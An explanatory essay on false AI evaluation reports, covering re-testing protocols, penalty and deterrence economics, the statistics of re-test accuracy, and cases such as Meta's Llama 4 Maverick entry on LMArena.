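# False Reports of AI Evaluation Results: Penalties, Re-testing and How They Work Together

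## What a false evaluation report is and how re-testing works

AI developers test their own models and publish many of the results, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Customers use these results to choose products, and regulators have begun to use them when deciding what a developer may release. A developer therefore profits from good results on its own tests. A false evaluation report gives a result that the model would not get if someone ran the stated test honestly. The usual remedy is to have someone else repeat some of the tests and to penalize developers whose reports fail the check. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty, the share of reports that are re-tested and the accuracy of the re-test.

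### The protocol, step by step

The developer is the company or team that builds the model and reports its results. The evaluator receives the reports and acts on them, and may be a regulator, a public institute or a leaderboard (a website that ranks models by score). Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 80% on a test, when the model's true score is 75%. The true score, *t*, is the average the model would get over many honest runs of the stated test. We use an average because language models answer with some randomness, so two honest runs rarely give the same score. Nobody can observe *t* directly, including the developer, who sees only the results of its own runs.

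The protocol then goes as follows:

1. The developer runs the test, perhaps several times, and learns roughly where *t* lies.
2. It sends the evaluator a report, *r*, and states which version of the model it tested and under what settings.
3. The evaluator picks some reports to check. The re-test share, *s*, is the probability that it picks any given one.
4. For each report it picks, the evaluator (or a tester working for it) runs the evaluation afresh and gets a result, *x*.
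5. It compares *x* with *r*, with some tolerance for chance.
6. It accepts the report or imposes a penalty, *F*, which might be a fine, removal from a ranking or a public correction.

In the example, *r* is 80 and *t* is 75. If the re-test gives 76 and the evaluator tolerates a gap of 3 points, the report fails, whereas an honest report of 75 would have passed. If the re-test happened to give 78, the false report would pass. An honest report can also fail if the re-test score is off by chance. If the evaluator never picks the report for re-testing, the developer keeps the gain from lying, *G*, which is whatever it gets from the extra five points. When the evaluator re-tests one report in ten, nine out of ten false reports are never checked.

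The developer has to commit to a number before it knows whether the evaluator will check. Otherwise, it could lie whenever it knew there would be no check. The model in step 4 also has to be the same as the model in step 2, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds.

### Which way developers have reason to lie

The familiar kind of false report overstates a model's ability. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* that inflated results help companies attract investment and users. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add downloads, citations and public trust to the benefits. If a company reports 80% for a model that scores 75%, its customers get a less capable model than they paid for, and a rival that truthfully reports 77% is ranked below it.

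A developer can also overstate safety, for example by reporting that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when the real figure is 90%. It can then release the model sooner and sell to cautious customers, while much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything. Even an accurate refusal rate makes the model look somewhat safer than it is. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because attackers keep finding new ways to get around refusals.

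When a test measures dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score instead. Suppose the 75% is a true score on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. A report of 60% might keep the model below the level that requires expensive safeguards or a delayed release. A model that refuses to answer scores low whatever it knows, so a careless re-test with safeguards on could also come out at 60% and seem to confirm the false report. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed practice in early 2025, outside evaluators were mostly testing models with their safeguards on. The developers' own disclosures also varied. Google reported dangerous-ability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, Anthropic reported them for Claude 3 and 3.5 only on a version that seldom refuses, and OpenAI reported both for its o1 model.

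So the evaluator needs to know whether the developer has reason to overstate or understate a result before it can interpret a gap between *r* and *x*. It should worry when the re-test result is well below the report on a coding test, or well above it on a weapons test. Some tests give a developer reason to do both. Skill at finding software flaws appeals to security firms but concerns regulators, so the same developer could have reason to exaggerate it to the firms and play it down to the regulators.

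### How 75% becomes 80%

A report is most plainly false when a developer claims, for example, 80% on a test but never got that score, or got it with a different model or different settings from those it states. Leech and colleagues list 44 practices that can distort reported results. They include outright fabrication only for completeness, and most of the practices they list are less clear-cut.

A developer can report results selectively without giving a false number. If single runs of a model scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of 27 runs will on average score close to 80%, and the developer can report that run without mentioning the other 26. The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the chatbot leaderboard LMArena, which found that one provider had tested that many private variants. Providers could withhold scores they disliked,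 and the study concludes that choosing the best one biased the published ratings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* countered that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that when the same model is entered twice, its two scores agree within the margin of error, for example 1069 and 1054. This answers a charge of favouritism better than the statistical point, because a developer that may keep the higher of two such scores gains 15 points from noise alone. Private variants do differ, however, so if the developer releases the winner, some of its lead may be real, and a fresh run removes the part that was due to luck.

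Tuning to the test is harder to catch. The developer, or the web data it trains on, exposes the model to the test questions or close copies of them. Leech and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to test data. In the running example, the model might solve 80% of the published questions but only 75% of new questions of the same type. Anyone who repeats the published test will get about 80% and confirm the report. The report is then strictly true, but a buyer who infers that the model will do as well on new questions is wrong. Only a test with new questions can reveal the difference. Branford and Kraft describe a case where outsiders had reason to wonder whether a model had been trained on the test. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, then advertised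 its o3 model with the results, and its promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Their account does not establish that OpenAI broke the promise, but a reader of the score could not tell whether it had.

A gap between a reported score and a re-test can also come from honest error. Leech and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on a standard multiple-choice exam under one piece of testing software than under two others, because of tiny differences in how each laid out the questions. On a hard science test called GPQA, ten runs can differ by as much as 10% from best to worst. Either effect could produce a five-point gap without any dishonesty. Leech and colleagues also judge that 8 of 10 practices that leak test data into the model could plausibly be accidents, as could 5 of 10 that involve picking favourable comparisons and 5 of 12 that involve misreporting.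 A re-test measures a gap but does not show whether it was intentional, so a penalty based on the gap alone will also fall on the careless and the unlucky.

### Llama 4, April 2025

The best-known dispute of this kind doesn't fit any of these descriptions neatly. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick partly by citing its rating on LMArena, a site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena uses the votes to calculate ratings like those of chess players. Meta reported a rating of 1417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". That rating put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

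Meta did not offer the experimental version for download. Users soon noticed that the public Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the model on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter commentary written at the time, called the results "fake" and objected that Meta had not released the model behind its main marketing claim. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's favour that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly.

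LMArena responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to please human voters, and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests for public review, promised to update its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, in effect re-testing the model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the released model stood 32nd on 12 April. The fall of thirty places exaggerates the difference in performance, because neighbouring models' scores often differ only slightly, but it is far too large to be due to chance.

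Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* mentions a Meta executive who rejected the charge of manipulating benchmark scores. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a news digest, says Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to reproduce results. Faulty hosting could explain some disappointing scores elsewhere, but not the leaderboard entry, which Meta itself described as a different version.

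In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun was senior at Meta, but he had said that he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms with the new management to start a company built on a rival approach. His account agrees with what Meta had published about the leaderboard, but goes further than anything Meta has acknowledged about the other benchmarks.

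The score was accurate in the protocol's terms, because LMArena ran the test and the experimental model earned its 1417. But the model in the report was not the one people could use. LMArena re-tested Maverick because users complained, not because it drew the model at random, and the penalty was a public rebuke and a lower place on the leaderboard. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since changed its rules to address this problem. Under the version dated 30 April 2026, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, so a developer that did what Meta did in 2025 would first have to sign a false statement. If the tested and released models differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

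### How many reports anyone checks

Maverick got a second test because it was famous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of how often that happens. It covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, which make up 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of these pairings.

The single party reporting a result is often an independent tester, so the 98% figure does not mean that 98% of developers' claims go unchecked. Of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 186 came from outsiders, and on the widely used exam MMLU-Pro only 6 of 401 models had a result from the developer alone. Results from both the developer and an outsider are rare. Reuel and colleagues compare 180 such pairings, about 0.4% of the total. Only the developer has reported results for 15.1% of pairings on agentic benchmarks (tests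 in which the model carries out multi-step tasks), 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance because the corpus holds only published results that its contributors have collected, so it may leave out tests of dangerous abilities that developers run in private.

When two organisations score a model on the same measure, their results often differ. Reuel and colleagues found a difference above their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 such groups. For GPT-5 on one mathematics test, the published scores run from 84.7% to 98.9%. Little of this is evidence of lying, since the threshold ignores chance variation and the testers may have used different settings. Usually nobody can check whether the settings differed, because 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting that a re-tester would need. In the 180 pairings with reports from both outsiders and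 developers, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings, while developers had filled in none. Step 2 of the protocol is therefore mostly missing, and a re-tester who finds 75% where the developer found 80% has to guess whether the settings explain the difference.

Developers' own technical reports also show little outside checking. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, drew a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that 8 included any third-party evaluation. Language models coded the reports and no human has checked the coding, though the two main coders agreed well on this item. The count may overstate how much checking there was, because developers choose which outside results to print. In 22 of the 40 reports, some or all of the scores for competing models came from other reports, so one developer's unchecked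 80% can become the figure that the next developer tries to beat.

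## How large a penalty deters a false report

A developer considering a false report can weigh what it would gain against the penalty it might face. Economists have studied this comparison since the eighteenth century, usually for theft, pollution or tax evasion. Becker (1974) gave the theory its modern form in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. In his model, a person commits an offence if it offers more on average than other uses of the same time and money. The authorities can change that person's decision by altering either the chance of punishment or its size.

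### If the re-test makes no mistakes

Suppose the re-test flags every false report and no honest one. A developer that lies gains *G* and pays *F* if the evaluator re-tests its report, which happens with probability *s*. On average the lie earns *G* − *sF*, while an honest report earns nothing extra and costs nothing. Lying therefore does not pay when

*sF* ≥ *G*.

If a false report is worth $10m to the developer and the penalty is $50m, the evaluator has to re-test 20% of reports to deter it, because a 20% chance of losing $50m costs $10m on average. This assumes the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about averages. A developer that would rather lose $10m for certain than take a 20% chance of losing $50m is easier to deter.

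The evaluator rarely knows *G*, so it may be more useful to treat *sF* as the largest gain that a given policy can deter. Re-testing 20% of reports with a $50m penalty deters lies worth up to $10m but not one worth $30m. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) instead give a basic rule, which they trace to Bentham, that sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a false report costs customers $25m and the evaluator re-tests 20% of reports, the fine is $125m. They choose this rule because it permits acts that do more good than harm, such as pollution that would be very expensive to prevent. It's hard to think of a false report that deserves the same tolerance. Still, an evaluator may find it easier to estimate the harm to customers than the developer's private gain, and the rule deters any lie that earns the developer less than it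 costs customers.

### If the re-test makes mistakes

Real re-tests miss some false reports and flag some honest ones. Let the detection rate, *β*, be 0.8 and the false alarm rate, *α*, be 0.05 (the next section explains where such numbers come from). A developer that lies now expects *G* − *sβF*. An honest developer expects −*sαF*, because the evaluator will sometimes fine it by mistake. Lying does not pay when the honest developer does at least as well:

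*s*(*β* − *α*)*F* ≥ *G*.

A penalty's deterrent effect depends on the difference between the rate at which re-tests flag false reports and the rate at which they flag honest ones. Missing a false report weakens deterrence as much as flagging an honest one, because the first error lowers the expected penalty for lying and the second raises the expected penalty for honesty. Png added this point to the theory in 1986, according to Polinsky and Shavell. If a re-test flagged honest and false reports equally often, no penalty of any size would deter lying.

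With *G* at $10m and *F* at $50m, the condition gives these results:

| Re-test | Reports to re-test | Average fines per honest report |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 20% | $0 |
| *β* = 0.95, *α* = 0.01 | 21% | $0.11m |
| *β* = 0.8, *α* = 0.05 | 27% | $0.67m |

The $0.67m is an average: one honest report in 75 leads to a $50m fine, and the rest lead to none. Switching to the more accurate re-test reduces the number of re-tests by only about a fifth, but it cuts the burden on honest developers to about a sixth of what it was.

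Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that some mistakes do not weaken deterrence in this way. A person can be wrongly convicted of someone else's theft whether or not they steal themselves, so that risk gives them no reason to steal. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) defended Png's result. Png's version seems to fit most re-tests, since the usual false alarm is a mistake about the developer's own report. Lando's point would apply if the evaluator fined a developer for a misleading result that another company had published about its model.

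So far a developer that gets caught has kept its $10m. That is realistic if it has already closed a funding round or sold a year of subscriptions. If the evaluator can also take the gain away, the liar expects (1 − *sβ*)*G* − *sβF*, and lying does not pay when

*s*[*βG* + (*β* − *α*)*F*] ≥ *G*.

The evaluator then needs to re-test 22% of reports instead of 27%, or 18% instead of 21% with the more accurate re-test. But taking back the gain does little without a further penalty. If *F* is zero, the developer has nothing to lose by lying, so the condition holds only when the evaluator re-tests every report and catches every lie. American income tax comes close to this case. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that in 1995, when the authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns and usually added a 20% penalty to the unpaid tax, each dollar of underpayment cost the taxpayer about two cents on average.

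### Whether people respond as the formula predicts

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested Png's claim on 192 students in Milan. Each student could steal €10 from an anonymous partner and keep it. Everyone knew the odds that a thief would have to pay a €10 fine, and the odds that a student who did not steal would have to pay the same fine by mistake.

In the first experiment, 48 students made the choice under several sets of odds. When the check made no mistakes, 29.2% of them stole, even though the fine exactly cancelled the gain. When the check missed half the thieves, 81.3% stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half the honest students, 86.5% stole, and when it missed a quarter of the thieves and fined a quarter of the honest students, 77.1% did. Under all three faulty checks, theft earned €5 more than honesty on average, so the formula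 predicts equal theft rates, and the observed rates were fairly close to each other.

The second experiment used 144 new students, who each decided once whether to steal. Theft was 75.0% when half the thieves escaped the fine and 91.7% when half the honest students were fined by mistake, so false alarms weakened deterrence more. Rizzolli and Stanca explain this by what the students stood to lose. Students in both groups started with €10. A mistaken fine would leave an honest student with nothing, while a thief who escaped would go home with €20, and most people value their first €10 more than their second. Two further groups support this explanation. Of the students who started with nothing and might escape the fine if they stole, 94.4% stole. Of those who started with €20 and risked a mistaken fine, 77.8% stole. When students had the same €10 at stake, whether their first or their second,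 the kind of error made no significant difference to theft.

If this carries over to developers, false alarms should weaken deterrence most among small companies that a single fine could ruin. It may not, because the participants were students playing for €10, the error rates were 25% to 50%, and every participant was checked. Unlike the students, a large developer also has lawyers and accountants to work out the odds.

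Rizzolli and Stanca also describe a theft experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair in which subjects stole less under a slight threat of detection than under a larger one. Deterrence worked as expected only when the penalty became severe. One interpretation is that a modest penalty leads people to calculate whether stealing is worthwhile instead of relying on their own reluctance to steal. If so, that is a reason to worry about token fines.

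### Why a huge penalty looks cheap

Since deterrence depends on the product of *s* and *F*, an evaluator can re-test less if it fines more. Here is the $10m lie again, with the less accurate re-test and 1,000 reports a year:

| Penalty | Re-tests per year | False alarms per 1,000 honest reports | Average fines per honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.3m | 1,000 | 50 | $0.67m |
| $50m | 267 | 13 | $0.67m |
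| $500m | 27 | 1.3 | $0.67m |
| $5bn | about 3 | 0.13 | $0.67m |

Deterrence is the same in every row, but the evaluator's costs fall by more than 99% from top to bottom. The last column does not change because an evaluator that re-tests just often enough to deter false reports imposes average fines of *αG*/(*β* − *α*) on honest developers, which does not depend on *F*. With a larger penalty, honest developers are fined by mistake less often but pay more each time, so the average amount they pay stays the same.

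Becker drew the general conclusion that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society does best to catch almost nobody and very heavily punish the few it catches. He thought the saving in police and court costs might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction.

Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) reached a similar result in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, a paper on mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that designs rules for people with private information. They wanted rules under which honesty is plainly the best choice, even for someone who cannot work out what others will do. They show that with large enough fines, the organiser needs to check only a fixed number of participants on average, however many take part. But they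 doubt that anyone could enforce fines of that size. Their result also requires the organiser to be able to check every participant. No fine deters a developer that knows nobody can re-test its report, and Reuel and colleagues found that most published results lack at least one setting that a re-tester would need.

### Penalties that nobody can collect

Suppose the law limits the penalty to $1m. Even if the evaluator re-tests every report, lying costs only $0.75m more than honesty on average, and it earns $10m. More re-testing cannot close that gap. The evaluator could do better by also taking back the gain, but it would need the more accurate re-test and would have to apply it to 96% of reports. (A later section gives the caps that actually apply to AI developers.)

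Bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose to a fine. A start-up with $20m in assets can lose only $20m, even if the fine is $50m, so the evaluator would have to re-test 67% of its reports instead of 27% to deter it. If the start-up has less than $13.3m, even re-testing every report would not be enough. A $50m fine may therefore deter a large company but have little effect on a small one that hopes a single impressive score will save it.

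Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar problem inside companies, where an employee who rigs a bid may have too little money for the employer to punish effectively. They therefore see a case for personal criminal liability, including prison. An employee who inflates a score to win a bonus is in much the same position.

A limit on penalties matters less if an honest report would earn a lot. Under the strictest form of limited liability, the developer can lose only what its report would have earned. Suppose an honest report would earn $40m and a false one $50m, and the evaluator responds to a flag by removing the model from a ranking, which wipes out all the earnings. Re-testing 26% of reports is then enough without any fine, because a liar risks $40m of honest earnings to gain another $10m. A developer whose honest report would earn almost nothing has little to lose by lying.

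Large penalties can also make re-testing less effective. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. Similarly, an evaluator that would fine a company $50m based on one re-test might want far more evidence before fining it $5bn. If that caution halved the detection rate, the evaluator would need roughly twice as many re-tests, which would cancel only part of the saving from the larger penalty. A larger penalty also gives developers more reason to hide a false result, which can do greater damage, as a later section explains.

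### What honest developers do about false alarms

A 1.3% chance of losing $50m and a 0.013% chance of losing $5bn both cost a company about $0.67m on average, but the first may be tolerable, while a $5bn loss could end the company. Polinsky and Shavell show that when people dislike risk, the best fine is generally below the maximum, even though the authorities then have to spend more on detection. Mistaken fines strengthen the case for a lower fine, because honest people usually far outnumber offenders and so make up most of those at risk of a ruinous one.

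An honest developer can protect itself from a mistaken penalty by understating its result. If its model's true score is 75% and the evaluator tolerates a gap of 3 points, a report of 73% is much less likely to fail than one of 75%. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same behaviour in safety law, where people take more care than the rules require so that a court will not find them at fault by mistake. Customers still get the wrong score, even though the developer has not deceived them for its own gain.

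An honest developer can also stop submitting reports. If publishing a score brings in less than $0.67m, the developer loses money on average by submitting it, so a voluntary scheme would tend to lose small companies and minor models first. Png's remedy was a subsidy for taking part, which here would be $0.67m for every report submitted. Since honest and dishonest developers would receive the same amount, the subsidy would not make lying more attractive. If all the reports were honest, the fines collected by mistake would cover its cost on average. But the scheme would be awkward to defend in public, because the evaluator would be paying out money it had wrongly taken from a few companies. A lower false alarm rate serves the same purpose and is easier to explain, since the more accurate re-test reduces the necessary subsidy to $0.11m.

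### Small lies and large ones

A flat penalty can also deter small lies while leaving larger ones profitable. Suppose each extra point on the report is worth $2m, so that claiming 80% for a model that scores 75% earns an extra $10m and claiming 90% earns an extra $30m. The evaluator re-tests 27% of reports and fines any false one $50m. The five-point lie no longer pays. The fifteen-point lie is easier to detect, but even if the re-test always catches it, it costs only $12.7m more than honesty on average, so the developer would do best to claim 90%.

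Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. It gives someone who is going to offend anyway a reason to do less harm. The idea goes back to Beccaria and Bentham, and the term apparently comes from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter who does $100 of damage with every gallon of waste. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, the polluter has a reason to stop after each gallon.

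The obvious fix is to scale the penalty to the gap between the report and the re-test. At $10m a point, the five-point lie still costs the developer about $50m if the evaluator catches it, but the fifteen-point lie costs about $150m. With the same 27% re-test share, the expected penalty for the larger lie is about $40m, more than the $30m the developer gains from it. Honest developers benefit too, because most false alarms involve gaps only slightly above the tolerance and so bring smaller penalties.

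Scaling the penalty works only if the evaluator can collect $150m. With a $50m cap, the penalty stops rising at five points, and larger lies again carry no extra penalty. The evaluator would then have to re-test about 63% of reports to deter the fifteen-point lie. At that rate, a $21m penalty is enough to deter the five-point lie, so the evaluator need not fine small gaps the full $50m. Polinsky and Shavell make this argument about police patrols and tax audits, which detect minor and serious offences together. Once the authorities check often enough to deter serious offences, they can set lower fines for minor ones. If false alarms produce only small gaps, the lower fine reduces an honest developer's average cost from $1.6m to $0.67m.

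How steep the penalty scale must be depends on how the rewards are divided. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies people who claim shares of an estate that is too small to pay everyone. Claimants pay a charge for each false dollar they claim and a lower one for proving each true dollar. To deter false claims, the charge on a false dollar must be at least as large as the most that claiming one more dollar could bring in. If the court divides the estate in proportion to the claims, that charge must be a full dollar, and honesty is guaranteed only if true claims cost nothing to prove. With two claimants and a division rule from the Talmud, a charge of fifty cents is enough, and honesty is guaranteed even if proving a true claim costs up to fifty cents per dollar. An evaluator might likewise be able to use smaller penalties if the benefits of a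 high score rose more gradually, but on leaderboards they tend to rise sharply near the top because first place attracts most of the attention.

Zumer and colleagues assume that a slightly larger claim never brings a sudden jump in the payout, but safety rules often contain such jumps. Suppose a model scores 61% on a test of weapons knowledge, and expensive safeguards become compulsory at 60%. A report of 59%, only two points too low, could save the developer the full $10m. At $10m a point, the penalty would be about $20m, but a re-test that allows a gap of 3 points would seldom flag the report. To deter this lie, the evaluator needs a re-test precise enough to tell 59% from 61%.

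## How accurate a re-test can be

An evaluator mainly needs enough questions to tell a score of 59% from one of 61%. A re-test only samples what the model can do, so its result varies by chance around the true score. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Asking more questions does not reduce other errors, which arise when the evaluator runs the model differently from the developer or runs a different model.

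### Choosing the number of questions

Take the developer that reports 80% for a model with a true score of 75%. The evaluator draws *n* new questions at random from the kind the test covers and marks each answer right or wrong. If the report were honest, the result would average *r*, with a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true average) of √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). The evaluator decides what false alarm rate, *α*, it can accept and flags any result below

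*c* = *r* − *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

For an *α* of 5%, *z* is 1.645, because an honest result falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its average 5% of the time. The detection rate is the chance that a model with true score *t* lands below the same line:

*β* = Φ[(*c* − *t*)/√(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*)],

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. With 500 questions, an honest 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the evaluator flags results below 77.1%. That line is about one standard error above 75%, and the re-test catches the lie 86% of the time. With 100 questions the line drops to 73.4%, below the model's true score, and the re-test usually misses the lie.

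| Questions | Flag results below | Detection rate | Reports to re-test | Average fines per honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.4% | 36% | 65% | $1.63m |
| 198 | 75.3% | 54% | 41% | $1.02m |
| 500 | 77.1% | 86% | 25% | $0.62m |
| 1,000 | 77.9% | 98% | 21% | $0.54m |

The last two columns use the earlier example of a $10m gain and a $50m penalty. A 100-question re-test can still deter the lie, but the evaluator has to run it on 65% of reports, and honest developers pay more than twice as much in mistaken fines as they would with 500 questions. (The science test GPQA Diamond has 198 questions.) The two imperfect re-tests in the previous section would need about 420 questions (*β* = 0.8, *α* = 0.05) and about 1,080 questions (*β* = 0.95, *α* = 0.01).

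Larger lies take fewer questions to catch. If the developer claimed 90% for the same model, 100 questions would catch the lie 99% of the time. Telling a reported 59% from a true 61% with *β* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05 takes about 3,700 questions. Because the reported score there is lower than the true one, the evaluator flags results above a threshold instead of below one.

An evaluator that can only afford 100 questions could accept more false alarms instead. If it flags everything below 77.5%, it catches 72% of the five-point lies and 27% of the honest reports. The difference between the two rates rises from 31 to 45 points, so it needs to re-test only 44% of reports. But honest developers now pay $5.9m each on average, which few would put up with. (How to divide a fixed number of questions among many reports is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

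### When the reported figure is noisy too

These formulas treat the reported 80% as an exact claim about the true score, but an honest developer also has only a sample. If it used *m* questions and the evaluator uses *n* different ones, the gap between their results has a standard error of about √(*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)). With 500 questions each, that is 2.5 points instead of 1.8. An evaluator that still flagged scores below 77.1% would flag about 12% of honest reports. It could restore the 5% rate by tolerating a gap of 4.2 points, but it would then catch only 67% of developers that simply write down 80%. It is better to make the developer measure more carefully. If its report is based on 5,000 questions, the detection rate returns to 84%.

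If a developer reports only its best run, the figure is even noisier and is biased in the developer's favour. The evaluator can require the average of all runs of one model, but hidden variants are harder to allow for. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead might be due to luck. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to get lucky on the same questions. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

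Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to count as statistical evidence, even assuming there were no hidden variants. This limits the use of re-testing to police a leaderboard, because a developer can often gain a place with an exaggeration far smaller than any affordable re-test would detect.

### The same questions or new ones

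An evaluator can make its re-test much more precise by repeating the developer's own questions. Suppose the 75% model always solves 65% of them, never solves 15%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Only the results on that last group vary between runs, so a run of 500 questions has a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 1.9 and would almost always expose a false claim of 80%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Wang with separating the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise in the model's answers in 2025, and with showing that comparisons on shared questions can be several times more powerful. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which 969 shared questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

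But re-testing with the same questions cannot show whether a model was tuned to them. ExecutiveGov reports that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score across the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the old questions checks benchmark accuracy, and checking generalized accuracy requires new ones. The evaluator has to establish which of the two the developer was claiming before it penalises anyone.

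New questions also need to be independent of each other. Suppose 500 questions come in groups of five, each group about one passage of text, and a model that gets one question right tends to get the others in its group right. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the group size and *ρ* is the correlation within the group. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 500 questions give about as much information as 227 independent ones. An evaluator that overlooked the correlation would flag 13% of honest reports while believing it flagged 5%. An evaluator that corrected for it would catch the lie 59% of the time instead of 86%.

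Such oversights seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If an evaluator used such standard errors to set its tolerance, its nominal 5% false alarm rate would actually be between 16% and 26%. Better software exists, such as *evalci* (2026), a programming library that corrects for repeated answers to the same question and calculates how many questions are needed to detect a given gap.

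### Eight scores, re-tested

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared its GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Its standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, and it found no significant difference for any model. For Llama 4 Maverick, which had attracted much suspicion, Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67.0%. Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare.

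I think that is a fair reading, but the comparison could have missed a lot of exaggeration. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points and the two-sided test that Epoch used, a five-point exaggeration would go undetected more than half the time. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers (the other came from an outside tester), and six of those seven were slightly above Epoch's. The average excess was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Epoch may also have allowed too much for noise. Its standard errors appear to include chance variation from the choice of questions, although everyone was presumably using the same 198. That would help explain why no gap exceeded one standard error. The sample also has only one model per developer, on one well-known test where a false score would be unusually easy to check.

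### Different settings, different scores

Epoch AI also tested how much the setup affects a model's score by running gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). The averages ranged from 74% to 80%. This spread was not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and Epoch saw as much variation with a single setup. So prompts may matter little for a modern model on a simple test of this kind.

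Much more depends on the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools and feeding it the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

The company that hosts the model can matter more still. Many firms serve the same open-weight models through an API, which lets other programs send questions to a model. Epoch found hosts that returned empty answers, cut answers short or refused requests when busy. One did not apply the setting for how long the model should reason. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's chart for GLM-4.6, which scores about 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, unlike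 in its normal testing, so the chart shows a wider gap than a careful re-tester would see. But hosting problems were worst for new models, which evaluators most want to test quickly.

Even small faults of this kind can ruin a re-test. If one request in twenty fails and the evaluator marks the failures as wrong, a model with an honestly reported score of 80% will score about 76% on the re-test, and a 500-question re-test will flag the report 71% of the time. Asking more questions makes this worse, because a more precise re-test is more likely to detect a difference unrelated to honesty.

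An evaluator could widen its tolerance to allow for differences in setup, but it would then catch far fewer false reports. Suppose these differences shift scores up or down at random, with a standard deviation of three points. To keep false alarms at 5% with 500 questions, the evaluator has to tolerate a gap of 5.7 points, and it catches the five-point lie 42% of the time. With unlimited questions, it would still catch the lie only 51% of the time.

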